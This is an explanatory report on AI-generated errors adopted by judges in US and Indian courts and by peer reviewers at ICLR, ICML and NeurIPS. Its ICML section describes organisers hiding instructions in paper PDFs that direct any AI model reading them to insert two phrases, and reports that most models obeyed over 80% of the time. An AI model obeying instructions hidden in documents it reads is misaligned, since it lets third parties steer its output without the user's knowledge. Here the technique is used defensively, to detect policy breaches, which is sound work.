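Federal courts may correct clerical mistakes in their orders, such as a wrong date, and errors arising from oversight or omission, without reopening the decision. Wingate's letter to the Administrative Office contains a clerical mistake of its own, twice giving the case number as beginning with 21 instead of 25.

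Wingate relied on this power in his order of 1 August. He noted that neither side had asked him to dissolve or modify the restraining order, and said that his correction did not affect the substance of the ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. Grassley (2025) replied in a letter to Wingate that invented quotations and missing witnesses "do not appear to be simple slips of the pen". He contrasted Wingate's response with another case assigned to Wingate, in which a magistrate judge had made a lawyer explain under oath how non-existent authorities got into a brief.

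Wingate then gave the word "clerical" a broader meaning. He wrote in October that he had meant the mistakes came from a failure to confirm information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. Under that definition, nearly any hallucination is clerical if the judge would have ruled the same way without it.

In Judge Wingate's defense, he issued the corrected order within three days and it still blocked the law. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, made the same point at the appeal hearing on 31 August 2026. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. McDuff also argued that Wingate had made up his mind before anybody wrote the AI draft, the Star Herald reported. The two rulings in *CorMedix* also had the same outcome.

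But a court's reasons matter apart from the result, because the parties are entitled to know what the judge relied on and an appeal court reviews the reasons he gave. A judge can grant a restraining order only if the applicants are likely to suffer serious harm without one, and the false statement that three institutions had already cancelled programmes was evidence of that harm. The declarations would presumably have been evidence too. If the reasons can be replaced in three days without changing the result, a losing party may well wonder how much they contributed to it.

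### The Fifth Circuit's decision

The state appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (No. 25-60496). Ten days before the hearing, the court told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over. Anthony Shults, representing the state, said one should. He complained about the AI draft, Wingate's description of the errors as merely clerical, and Wingate's refusal to explain them.

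On 22 October 2026 the court vacated the preliminary injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications" and called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The opinion confirmed that *Cousins* does not exist and that the corrected order still cited it.

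Mississippi can now enforce the law while the case continues. The fabrications that Robinson and Arrington described were in the July restraining order and its replacement, but the injunction that the court vacated was a separate ruling from August. Robinson reported that the majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, which could be enough to overturn an injunction without any AI error. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the plaintiffs lost their injunction because of a chatbot. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it gave the next judge about ten pages of instructions on how to approach that question.

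The change of judge is more closely tied to the false content. The Fifth Circuit treats reassignment as an extraordinary step and has two tests for it, both largely about fairness. Under these tests, the court considers, for example, whether the judge could set aside views he has already expressed and whether an observer might reasonably doubt his impartiality. Smith found that the case met both tests. He wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda.

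That accusation goes further than the AI errors can support. Carelessness would explain a made-up plaintiff as well as an agenda would, and the errors in *CorMedix* were also one-sided, though they came from an intern's research. Smith had other grounds, including the legal misreadings and Wingate's refusal to account for the errors. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined his opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, did not join the criticism, only the final paragraph, which ordered the injunction vacated and the case reassigned.

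The court did not sanction Wingate, and it relied on his own letter for how the errors arose. No court has therefore tested his account of the skipped review.

*CorMedix* never reached an appeal court in this way, and Neals kept the case. Procedural rules partly explain the difference, since a party can appeal an injunction at once, but a company that fails to get a lawsuit dismissed normally has to wait until the case ends. Neals had also withdrawn his opinion completely and spent four weeks on a new one, which gave CorMedix less to complain about.

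### From *CorMedix* to another lawsuit

Before Neals withdrew the *CorMedix* opinion, lawyers in a second case had submitted it to the court as supplemental authority, meaning a new ruling that a party sends in because it supports arguments already made. The lawyers represented shareholders of another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, who were suing in the same federal district over similar allegations.

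Outlook's lawyers, who had an interest in discrediting the opinion, told the court that it contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", as Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* reported. The shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw their citation of it. There is no sign that the second judge relied on the opinion, and one federal trial judge's ruling does not bind another.

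Still, the false statements had passed from a chatbot to an intern's draft, then into a federal opinion, and then into an argument before a different judge, all in about three weeks. They had also become harder to detect, because the ordinary check on a citation, whether the case exists and contains the quoted words, stops working once a court has adopted the error. If a lawyer had quoted the *CorMedix* opinion as saying that *Dang* described certain conduct as "classic evidence of scienter", a clerk who checked the citation would have found a real opinion containing exactly those words. She would have had to read *Dang* itself to discover the problem.

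The opinion's spread also helped expose its errors. Outlook's lawyers raised the inaccuracies earlier in July, before Lichtman wrote to Neals. His letter, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), mentioned that the errors were already being argued over in the *Outlook* case, which may be how he learned of them. A flawed opinion that no one cites could go uncorrected for much longer.

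Mississippi told Wingate that numerous news articles had repeated the false parts of his order, and that the resulting confusion was hard to clear up because readers could no longer see the original.

### Removing a flawed ruling from the docket

Neals and Wingate gave nearly the same reason for taking their rulings off the docket. They did not want anyone, including people representing themselves, to cite a faulty draft in future cases. Both added that the clerk's office would keep a copy under the usual retention rules.

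Grassley asked both judges to restore their original rulings to preserve "a transparent history" of the courts' actions. He also asked why neither replacement had the word "corrected" at the top. The state argued that Wingate should restore his original because the case would probably go to the Fifth Circuit, which would need a complete record (Vance and Bose, 2025, *Did federal judge use AI to write order?*).

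Wingate maintained that his staff had kept the docket transparent. They had entered a short order granting the state's motion and updated the entry for 20 July to show that a new order had replaced the old one on 23 July. According to the Fifth Circuit, he replaced the order without explanation, backdated the new version, refused to restore the original and kept it from public view.

These accounts mostly describe the same events. Someone who read the docket entries carefully could learn that the order had been replaced, but the new order was stamped 20 July and had no reference to an earlier version. Readers could not learn from either one what the errors had been, which was what the state and the public were asking about.

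Wingate also pointed out in his letter that the original was still available as an exhibit to a motion. The state had attached it to its 28 July motion asking him to restore the order, and he had denied that motion. The Fifth Circuit judges wrote that they were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached a copy. In *CorMedix*, the withdrawn opinion also stayed available because the losing party had filed it again, as an attachment to Lichtman's letter.

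Neals was somewhat more open in his replacement opinion. He wrote in a footnote on the tenth page that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it, so Grassley was wrong to complain that the replacement did not mention the earlier opinion. Grassley was right, however, that Neals did not mention the errors. A reader would take the first version for an unfinished draft and have no reason to suspect that its account of *Dang* was false.

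The judges have good reason to worry about future citations, because even specialist lawyers relied on the *CorMedix* opinion in the *Outlook* case. But they did so while it was still in force, which is a reason to withdraw a bad ruling quickly and tell anyone who has cited it. Deleting the ruling does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and it makes those copies harder to check, because a reader who finds a strange quotation can no longer open the original and see that the court withdrew it.

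Scientific journals usually deal with this by leaving a retracted paper online with a notice across every page. A court could mark a withdrawn ruling the same way, list what was false in it, and link to the replacement. Some people might still cite the withdrawn ruling by mistake, but the other side's lawyers could easily respond by pointing to the notice.

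## An Indian trial court's four non-existent precedents

Judge Wingate argued that the errors in his order did not affect its result. In January 2026 an Indian High Court accepted a similar argument for a trial judge who had cited four non-existent precedents. Five weeks later India's Supreme Court said that basing a decision on invented precedents was misconduct, although it had not yet heard full argument.

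*Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* is a property dispute from Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh. The plaintiffs sued in 2019 for a permanent injunction. In December 2024 the High Court told the trial court to appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports to the court. The commissioner had to find out, with a local surveyor's help, whether the disputed land lay within a property the first defendant had bought under a 1989 deed.

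The commissioner reported in July 2025. The defendants asked the trial court to strike out the report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used a surveyor. The junior civil judge refused on 19 August, holding that the report was evidence to weigh like any other and that the defendants could challenge it through cross-examination at trial.

In her order, she relied on *Subramani v. M. Natarajan*, *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, *Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha* and *Gajanan v. Ramdas*. She cited each with a volume and page number in *Supreme Court Cases*, a series of law reports. The reference for *Chidambaram Pillai* gave the year as 1071, presumably a slip for 1971. A careful reader could have questioned that date without opening a database.

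### Where the citations came from

The defendants' lawyer told the High Court that he could not find the cases by citation or name, and in September the court asked the trial judge to explain. The Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025* (2026) reports her answer that she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed the cases it displayed were real and relevant, and put them in her order. She searched the law journals and official databases only after the High Court asked, and found none of the four.

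Shrivastava's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026) and ThePrint's *Restriction vs regulation* (2026) instead report that a litigant cited the cases, but neither gives a source. The judge's own account is more credible because, if a litigant had supplied the cases, she could have reduced her share of the blame by saying so.

The judge therefore skipped the check, and no lawyer or clerk reviewed the AI tool's output before it went into the order. If she had run her later search before signing, she would have found that none of the four cited precedents existed.

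### Why the High Court upheld the order

Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari agreed that the four cases do not exist, but dismissed the defendants' petition. His argument runs as follows:

1. The judge cited the cases in good faith and did not intend to mislead anyone.
2. A higher court should set aside an order if the judge applied the wrong law or applied the right law incorrectly. A false citation alone is neither.
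3. The judge stated the law correctly. Under the civil procedure code and two genuine Supreme Court decisions, a commissioner's report is evidence that assists a court but does not bind it.
4. She also applied the law correctly. Unproven allegations of collusion were not enough to strike out the report, and the defendants lost nothing because they could still contest it at trial.

The judge's good faith explains why Tilhari did not criticize her more harshly. But under his test, the order would stand even if she had known the cases were fake, as long as the law was right.

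Tilhari's account of the law is convincing because he supported it with real authorities, but his application of it is less convincing. The High Court itself had required a surveyor's help, and the defendants said that the commissioner had gone ahead without one. Tilhari dealt with the allegation of collusion but did not return to the objection about the surveyor.

He added, however, that a court should set aside an order if relying on AI-generated cases had led the judge to apply the wrong law. In *Payne*, the prosecutor's invented quotations supported a disputed claim about jury instructions, so an appeal court using this test would have had to decide whether that claim was correct.

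### The Supreme Court's response

The defendants appealed, and on 27 February 2026 Justices P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India agreed to consider their petition. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), the justices wrote that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making. It would be a misconduct". They said legal consequences would follow, which they did not specify.

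The two courts were partly answering different questions. Tilhari asked whether the order could stand, while the Supreme Court described how the judge had reached it. Without contradicting itself, a court could uphold the order and still discipline the judge, or set the order aside and excuse her.

The statement about misconduct is also preliminary. The justices made it "at the outset", with no lawyer recorded for the plaintiffs, and said they needed to examine the issue in more detail. They asked for the views of the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers. They also told the trial court not to rely on the commissioner's report until they had decided the case.

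At a hearing on 5 May, the justices orally asked the Bar Council to set up a committee of experts. Bar and Bench's *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment, Supreme Court asks BCI* quotes them: "We are not passing any order". They also asked who is responsible when a judge's own research turns up a fake case. The Bar Council is an odd body to answer that, since it has no authority over judges.

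The justices partly blamed hallucinations on India's lack of its own "sovereign" language models. An Indian model could also invent cases, so a tool that retrieves real judgments from an official database would address the problem more directly.

Shrivastava reported that the next hearing would be on 26 May. No final ruling in *Gummadi* seems to have followed, but the same two justices gave a final judgment on the issue in another case that July.

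### A stricter rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*

The second case began when a bank applied to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai accepted the application in August 2024, citing six precedents. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), three of them do not exist. The other three are real judgments, one cited under the wrong name, but they do not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. An appeal tribunal listed all six in its own decision, noticed nothing wrong and upheld the result.

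On 2 July the Supreme Court set both decisions aside and sent the application back without saying who should win. It declared that a ruling based on even "an iota" of hallucinated precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the false material affected the outcome.

| Ruling in 2026 | Effect of false precedents on the order | View of the judge's conduct | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
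| High Court in *Gummadi*, January | None, if the law and its application are correct | A mistake made in good faith | Decided, but under challenge in the Supreme Court |
| Supreme Court in *Gummadi*, February | Not decided | Misconduct | Preliminary |
| Supreme Court in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, July | The order must be set aside | A "serious lapse" | Final |

The July judgment does not mention *Gummadi*, so it did not formally overrule Tilhari's ruling. But Supreme Court rulings bind the High Courts, which can hardly keep applying his test after this one. The Supreme Court has since set aside a customs penalty of 4.25 billion rupees because the customs authority had used fake AI-generated cases, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026).

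The July wording is milder than February's on the judge's own conduct. The justices reserved the word "misconduct" for lawyers who cite unverified AI-generated cases, and did not explain why judges' reliance on them was only a "serious lapse". They told the Bar Council to draw up disciplinary rules for lawyers but ordered nothing equivalent for judges or tribunal members. They also remarked on how hard it would be for courts to verify every case a lawyer cites, although in this case the bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the six precedents and that the tribunal had found them itself.

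### False reasons for a correct result

The practical case for Tilhari's approach is strong. Judges made citation mistakes long before AI, and a wrong page number is not normally a reason to decide a case again. The Vijayawada suit was already six years old, and a fresh hearing on the commissioner's report would probably have ended the same way. The July rule can also punish the wrong party. The bank had to seek a new decision on an application registered in 2023 because of errors it says it did not cause.

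But nobody could know that the Vijayawada order was legally sound until Tilhari found real authorities for it. A higher court had to redo the trial court's work, though the defendants eventually got genuine reasons.

A litigant who does not appeal never gets them. The false citations may also be why she gives up, since reading that four precedents are against her gives her good reason to think an appeal hopeless. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* notes that more than 43 million of India's 49 million pending cases are in the district courts, and that most litigants there cannot afford to go to a High Court.

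False citations also cast doubt on the rest of an order. The judge in *Gummadi* did not open the cases, so the AI tool may have supplied the legal principles as well as the case names. The High Court asked her only about the citations. Its test does not distinguish a judge who knew the law and added false citations from one who copied an AI tool's answer that happened to be right.

The July rule avoids this problem because nobody has to work out what influenced the judge, but it is too blunt. Read literally, it would void a judgment that rests on ten real precedents because the judge added one invented case. It also gives every losing party a reason to look for invented cases.

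A better rule would let an appeal court uphold the order only if it can give sound reasons of its own on every disputed point. Tilhari came close to meeting that standard, but to meet it fully he would have had to address the missing surveyor.

### Whether judges will still admit to using AI

The evidence that an AI tool produced the four citations in *Gummadi* comes from the judge herself. She gave her explanation before the Supreme Court called such a decision misconduct. A judge who gives the same answer now may face disciplinary action, and might prefer to blame a clerk or a litigant's papers. At least one lawyer has tried something similar. Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* reports that the court criticized the lawyer for blaming his clients and feigning ignorance of what he had filed.

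There is no evidence yet that Indian judges are hiding their use of AI because of the February statement. If judges did hide it, people could still detect invented cases by looking up the citations, but it would be harder to learn how the cases got into the order and whether the judge had used the same tool elsewhere. A judge who had relied on a chatbot for months would have the most to lose by admitting it, and her other orders would most need review.

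The main argument for a misconduct rule is deterrence. One advocate told ThePrint that looking up citations in a legal database takes less than ten minutes, but that is a lot for a busy trial judge. Law and Other Things cites a study of more than 1,700 district courts that found a median workload of 4,270 cases per judge per year, and calculates that this leaves 14 to 17 minutes per case on a hearing day. Many hearings need no legal research, but when one does, the judge has little time for it.

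Deterrence also works only on people who know the risk. The Vijayawada judge believed the references were genuine, so a penalty for citing fake cases might not have made her check them. After the publicity about her case, few Indian judges can claim not to know the risk.

A narrower rule could tell judges exactly what to do. According to Law and Other Things, the High Court in the state of Kerala requires district judges to verify AI results in an official database, and those who don't face disciplinary action. Applying this rule does not require anyone to decide whether a false citation was an error or misconduct.

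In June 2026 a committee of the Supreme Court of India published draft national rules for comment, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). The draft would bar officials from using a hallucination as an excuse for a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision". That wording might not cover a judge who reached the right result with false citations, so it is closer to Tilhari's view than to the July judgment.

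The draft would also require reasonable care to verify AI output, but would let the responsible official skip verification by recording the reasons in writing. This exception is hard to justify for citations, because it would let a judge omit the check that was missing in *Gummadi*.

The committee also proposes a database of AI incidents, which would depend partly on judges reporting their own mistakes. Judges would be more likely to report them if the rules treated a prompt admission as a reason for leniency and kept the heaviest penalties for concealment.

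## AI-written reviews and false references at the ICLR and ICML 2026 conferences

India's draft court rules would depend partly on judges reporting their own AI mistakes. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI research conferences, already required reviewers for its 2026 meeting to disclose any use of AI. It has not said how many reviewers disclosed using AI, and most of what we know about their use of it comes from software that looks for AI-written text.

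Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. Three or four researchers in the field usually review each paper without knowing who wrote it. Each reviewer lists strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gives the paper a score. The authors reply, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, often a more senior researcher, then weighs the reviews and recommends in a metareview whether to accept the paper. More senior organisers make the final decision.

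Reviewers and area chairs are both overseers. An area chair relies on a review because the reviewer is supposed to have read the paper closely. A reviewer who submits a chatbot's false statement makes the error her own, and the area chair may repeat it in the metareview. The authors can object, and they know their paper best, but they also want it accepted, so an area chair has some reason to discount what they say.

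### Fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026

ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. The conference received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355.

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, grew suspicious of the reviews his work received at ICLR because they were long, had many bullet points and asked for unusual statistical analyses, according to Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). ICLR makes its reviews public, and Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan them all for AI-generated text. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, took up the offer. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

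Pangram benefits commercially from finding a lot of AI text, but it ran a useful control by applying its software to ICLR's 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT existed. The software classified none of them as fully AI-generated, so it seldom mistakes unaided human writing for a chatbot's. The control doesn't cover reviewers who write their own notes and ask a chatbot to polish them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews, and that the detectors often classified human reviews polished by a chatbot as AI-written. Some of the 21% may therefore contain the reviewer's own judgments.

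ICLR let reviewers use AI to improve their writing, but held them responsible for the result. In November 2025 ICLR warned that false claims or invented references in a review would breach its code of ethics and could lead it to reject the reviewer's own papers. It asked authors who received such reviews to send evidence to the area chairs.

The organisers also ran two detectors on every review. When both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers emailed the area chair and left them to judge its quality. This is a sensible way to use a detector, because a flag only prompts the area chair to look more closely. But the area chair still has to check the review against the paper, which takes time. ICLR did not report how many reviews the detectors flagged, or how many of those an area chair found to contain a false claim.

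### False statements in individual reviews

The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects examples that researchers shared at the time. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because a chatbot could not read the figures and treated them as blank. Another insisted that key information was missing when the paper contained it, and the authors eventually withdrew the paper. A third pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its introductory remark.

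None of these examples fully establishes an adopted error. In the first two, the reviewers made false statements, but we can only infer that the statements came from AI. The pasted introduction is good evidence of AI use, but the blogger doesn't identify anything false in that review.

Reviewers can also make such mistakes without AI, for example by overlooking an appendix when tired. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who complained that a method had been tested only on Gopher, a model that is not publicly available. The reviewed paper pointed readers to an appendix with results for OPT, a public model.

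The blogger also describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews. Pangram's software classified both reviews as fully AI-generated. We don't know whether they were wrong, and once authors withdraw a paper, the area chair has no decision to make and little reason to find out.

### ICML's hidden instructions

In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using AI. For 2026, it surveyed past reviewers, found them divided, and introduced two policies. The conservative policy banned AI at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper, suggest criticisms or draft the review. Under either policy, ICML held reviewers responsible for everything they submitted, and it warned that it could discipline them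 for hallucinated content.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy for their paper. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid a message in the PDF of each paper, instructing any AI model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain the phrases. A person then read every flagged review to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had noticed the hidden message and was reporting it.

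*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reported that the test caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. For 51 of these reviewers, the test flagged more than half of their reviews, and ICML deleted every review they had written. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review in return for submitting their own work. ICML rejected 497 papers belonging to them.

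The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, across all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, at 1 in 10,000. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely to explain any of the 795 flagged reviews.

But 795 is a minimum, even for direct copying. In the organisers' experiments, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer who knew about it could delete the message or the phrases. Rewriting the chatbot's answer could also remove the phrases. In an anonymous survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues after the review process, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they were under the conservative policy (22.5%) admitted using AI. The hidden message had caught only about 1.5% of the reviews under that policy, and the survey excluded the people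 ICML had already caught. Many of those who admitted using AI had probably done so in ways that the test could not detect, such as asking it to explain a paper.

Agarwal and colleagues also stressed that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. ICML punished reviewers for breaking a promise, without checking whether the 795 reviews contained anything false. Because the test looked for the two phrases, it could catch an accurate review and miss an invented criticism written in the reviewer's own words. The test also flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, but ICML took no action on the flagged reviews. Some of those reviewers may only have asked a chatbot that had the PDF open to polish their text, which the policy allowed.

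### How often AI-written reviews are wrong

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism counted as correct if the reviewer had stated it clearly and the problem existed. The scientists also rated whether each correct criticism was significant and backed by enough evidence, and chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

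| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer but no more often than the worst. They also raised more significant problems, which is why GPT-5.2 came out ahead overall.

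These error rates may not apply to a reviewer who pastes a PDF into a chatbot. The models in the study could open the paper's code and supplementary files, search the web and run programs, and they had to support each criticism with quotations. That reviewer's chatbot would probably do worse, although newer models may do better. The ratings are also uncertain, because when two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time.

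A criticism can also be incorrect without misstating what is in the paper. For example, a reviewer may describe an experiment accurately but be wrong that it is too small. Song and colleagues tried to separate misstatements from errors of judgment in a dataset that combined this data with two earlier collections, for a total of 9,267 review comments. They counted a comment as wrong only if it made a claim about the paper that the paper did not support. By this definition, 2.5% of comments on natural-science papers and 4.8% of comments on language-processing papers were wrong. Both figures include human and AI comments. Many of the 14% to 18% of AI criticisms that the scientists rated incorrect were therefore probably errors of judgment.

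The human reviews of the *Nature* papers had a median of seven criticisms each. With an error rate of 2.5% per comment, and if errors were independent, a review of that length would have a 1 − 0.975⁷, or about 16%, chance of containing at least one false statement. If this also held at ICLR, which is a big assumption, about 2,600 of the 15,899 fully AI-generated reviews would contain a false statement about the paper, as would nearly 10,000 of the other reviews.

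Other researchers have found higher error rates in human reviews. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) examined reviews from AI conferences and found that 15.2% of the weaknesses rested on an incorrect premise, and that the papers under review already answered 26.4% of the questions. The study defined errors differently, so these rates don't show that people are less accurate than chatbots.

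In a smaller comparison, *Sem-Detect* (2026) used an AI model to look for false claims in human and AI reviews of 30 ICLR papers. It concluded that accuracy is not a reliable way to tell the two kinds of review apart. One possible reason is that AI reviews make fewer specific claims and so have less to get wrong, though a vague review can be accurate without helping an area chair.

We have good evidence that reviewers used AI at both conferences. But nobody appears to have checked the 15,899 ICLR reviews or the 795 ICML reviews against the papers, so we don't know how many AI errors the reviewers adopted.

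### Effects on scores and acceptance

Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. Fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR averaged about 4.4 points, compared with 4.1 for fully human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). This alone doesn't show that AI raised the scores, because the reviewers who used it may have been assigned better papers or been more generous anyway.

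Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) dealt with the first problem in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* by comparing reviews of the same paper. They found 10,945 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 that had at least one human review and one with signs of AI help. On a ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers about 0.24 points higher than other reviewers did. Most of the difference came from weak papers, which AI-assisted reviewers scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher.

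They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, review several hundred papers by itself. It gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. A reviewer who copied such a score would tell the area chair almost nothing about the paper. Human reviewers who used AI distinguished good papers from bad ones better than GPT-4o did alone, so many of them were presumably still using their own judgment.

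Area chairs used AI too. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in up to 49% of ICLR's 2025 metareviews. Papers with AI-assisted metareviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers with similar scores, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 55%. This doesn't mean that area chairs copied a chatbot's verdicts. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write metareviews for 230 papers, it recommended accepting only 19%, while the conference had accepted 47%. Perhaps area chairs write rejections more carefully and are more willing to let AI draft acceptances.

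ICML's organisers could test cause and effect because they assigned some policies at random. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed AI, they moved a random 10% to the conservative policy. Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no difference in outcomes. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Scores were also nearly identical in a second comparison, of randomly assigned reviewers who had assessed the same 940 papers.

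This is good evidence that ICML's ban on AI had little effect on which papers were accepted. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, since many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram's software classified 59% of sampled reviews as human-written for the papers that ICML had moved, and 37% for the others. Because the gap was only 22 percentage points, the difference in average scores would be about a fifth of AI's effect on a single review's score. If AI added 0.2 points to a score, the averages would differ by about 0.04, near the limit of what the trial could detect.

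The trial did not measure whether reviews were accurate. Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, but those reviews were also about 7% longer, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. Area chairs may therefore be rewarding long, fluent text, which chatbots produce easily.

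### Who checks the review

The reviewer is the first person who can catch a chatbot's false claim. In the ICML survey, 84% of reviewers who had used AI said they read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but about 17% did not say they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. The respondents were volunteers, and people tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figure may be higher.

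Asking a chatbot to find a paper's weaknesses and submitting the answer is a delegated check. About 15% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted using AI to identify strengths or weaknesses, which the policy prohibited. Another 41% had used it to check technical correctness, which the policy did not address. Neither use leads to an adopted error if the reviewer then looks at the relevant passage of the paper. Several respondents said their workload had led them to rely on AI more than they intended.

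Area chairs are also busy. ICML had 1,728 of them for more than 90,000 reviews, or about 53 reviews each. One wrote in the blog post *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that they had 16 papers to handle, substantially more than in any previous year. An area chair who reread every paper to test every criticism would redo much of the reviewers' work.

Nearly half of the area chairs in the survey had used AI themselves, often to combine the reviews of a paper into a summary. A chatbot given only the reviews cannot detect a false claim in one of them, and its summary may repeat the claim in the area chair's name. To check the claim independently, the area chair or the chatbot has to consult the paper.

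The authors' reply is therefore the most important safeguard. Authors need only a few minutes to see that a reviewer has overlooked an appendix, and they can give the page number. In the Georgia cases, by contrast, the losing side had to research the law to discover that a citation was false. Authors have less of an advantage when a reviewer faults them for ignoring an invented study, because they first have to establish that the study does not exist.

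### False references that reviewers missed

Authors also use AI, and reviewers often fail to notice when it invents a reference. The reviewers do not present the error as their own work, but readers may still trust the reference because the paper passed peer review.

GPTZero, another company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 false references in 53 of those papers, or about 1%. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

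Hallucinated citations usually survive a nominal check because they look right, but some of these contained obvious placeholders. One listed its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith, another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several had preprint numbers ending in XXXX. Anyone who read the reference list could have questioned them without opening a database, so the reviewers seem not to have checked the references at all. They may not consider this their job. ICML, for example, expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper, but not necessarily its appendices.

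Estimates of how common false references are vary widely. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025, several times GPTZero's figure. The two figures are hard to compare because GPTZero listed only references that its staff had confirmed, and said it had found hundreds more.

Automated checks also raise many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audited 5,514 citations in AI survey papers, 939 of which software had failed to verify. About 79% of those failures came from errors in reading the text and 16% from broken links. Only 5% looked like invented works. Russinovich and colleagues ran a second search, on the web, for references they could not find at first. This should have removed many such errors, but they still counted likely hallucinations,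 not confirmed ones. The true share of affected NeurIPS papers may well be between 1% and 5%.

The rise in false references is clearer. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with a hallucinated reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025, the most recent. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports an increase from 3 false references to 17 in one year at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium. The mistakes people make in references without AI would not explain such a sudden increase.

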